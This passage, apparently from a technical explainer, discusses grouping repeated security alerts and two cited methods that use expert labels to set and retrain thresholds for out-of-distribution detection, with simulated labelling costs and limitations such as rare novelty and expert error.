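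Grouping repeated alarms from one source is safer than treating them as added evidence. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that intrusion rules caused significantly more work for analysts if they did not limit repeated alerts or did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Better rule design reduced the workload at a security centre while maintaining coverage. But when the supercomputing centre's software merged the scans from one address into a single alert, it dropped the list of target machines, which made later investigations harder.

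### Updating the threshold from human labels

If people check the flagged inputs anyway, their labels can help set the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, start by sending every input to an expert. As labels accumulate, the system estimates the share of novel inputs it would miss at each threshold, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping misses below 5%. They treat the known class as positive, so the "false positives" in the title are misses. The expert also checks a random 20% of the inputs that pass, because otherwise nobody would see the misses.

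They prove that, with high probability, the miss rate stays below the limit as long as the novel and known inputs do not change. They also simulated how long the system takes to find a threshold that lets any input pass without a check:

| Base rate | Inputs until the first usable threshold | Novel inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

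The system always needs about 354 novel inputs, so at a base rate of 1% the expert would have to label about 35,000 inputs before the detector saved any work, and at 0.1% about 354,000. In a stream of a million inputs a day, the random checks alone would then add nearly 200,000 inputs to label each day. Checking a smaller share at random would reduce the labeling but make the estimate of the misses noisier.

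The method also does not limit false alarms. Only novel inputs affect the miss rate, so if fog raises the scores of all known animals, the threshold stays the same and false alarms increase.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the labels to retrain the novelty score as well as move the threshold. In streams made from benchmark images, 20% of them novel, this method kept misses below 5% and accepted over 40% more known images than updating the threshold alone, when both started from the same weak score. When the novel images changed to a kind more like the known ones, misses rose above the 5% limit for a while. In one such change, the retrained score did worse at first than the fixed score because it had specialised in the earlier kind.

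These experiments used a smaller safety margin than the proof, with constants chosen by tuning. Both methods also assume that the expert is always right, which matters more when novelty is rare. If the expert mislabels 1% of known inputs as novel and the true base rate is 0.1%, about ten mislabelled inputs enter the estimate for each novel one. The system then counts mislabelled inputs that it did not flag as misses, so it flags more and more known inputs.
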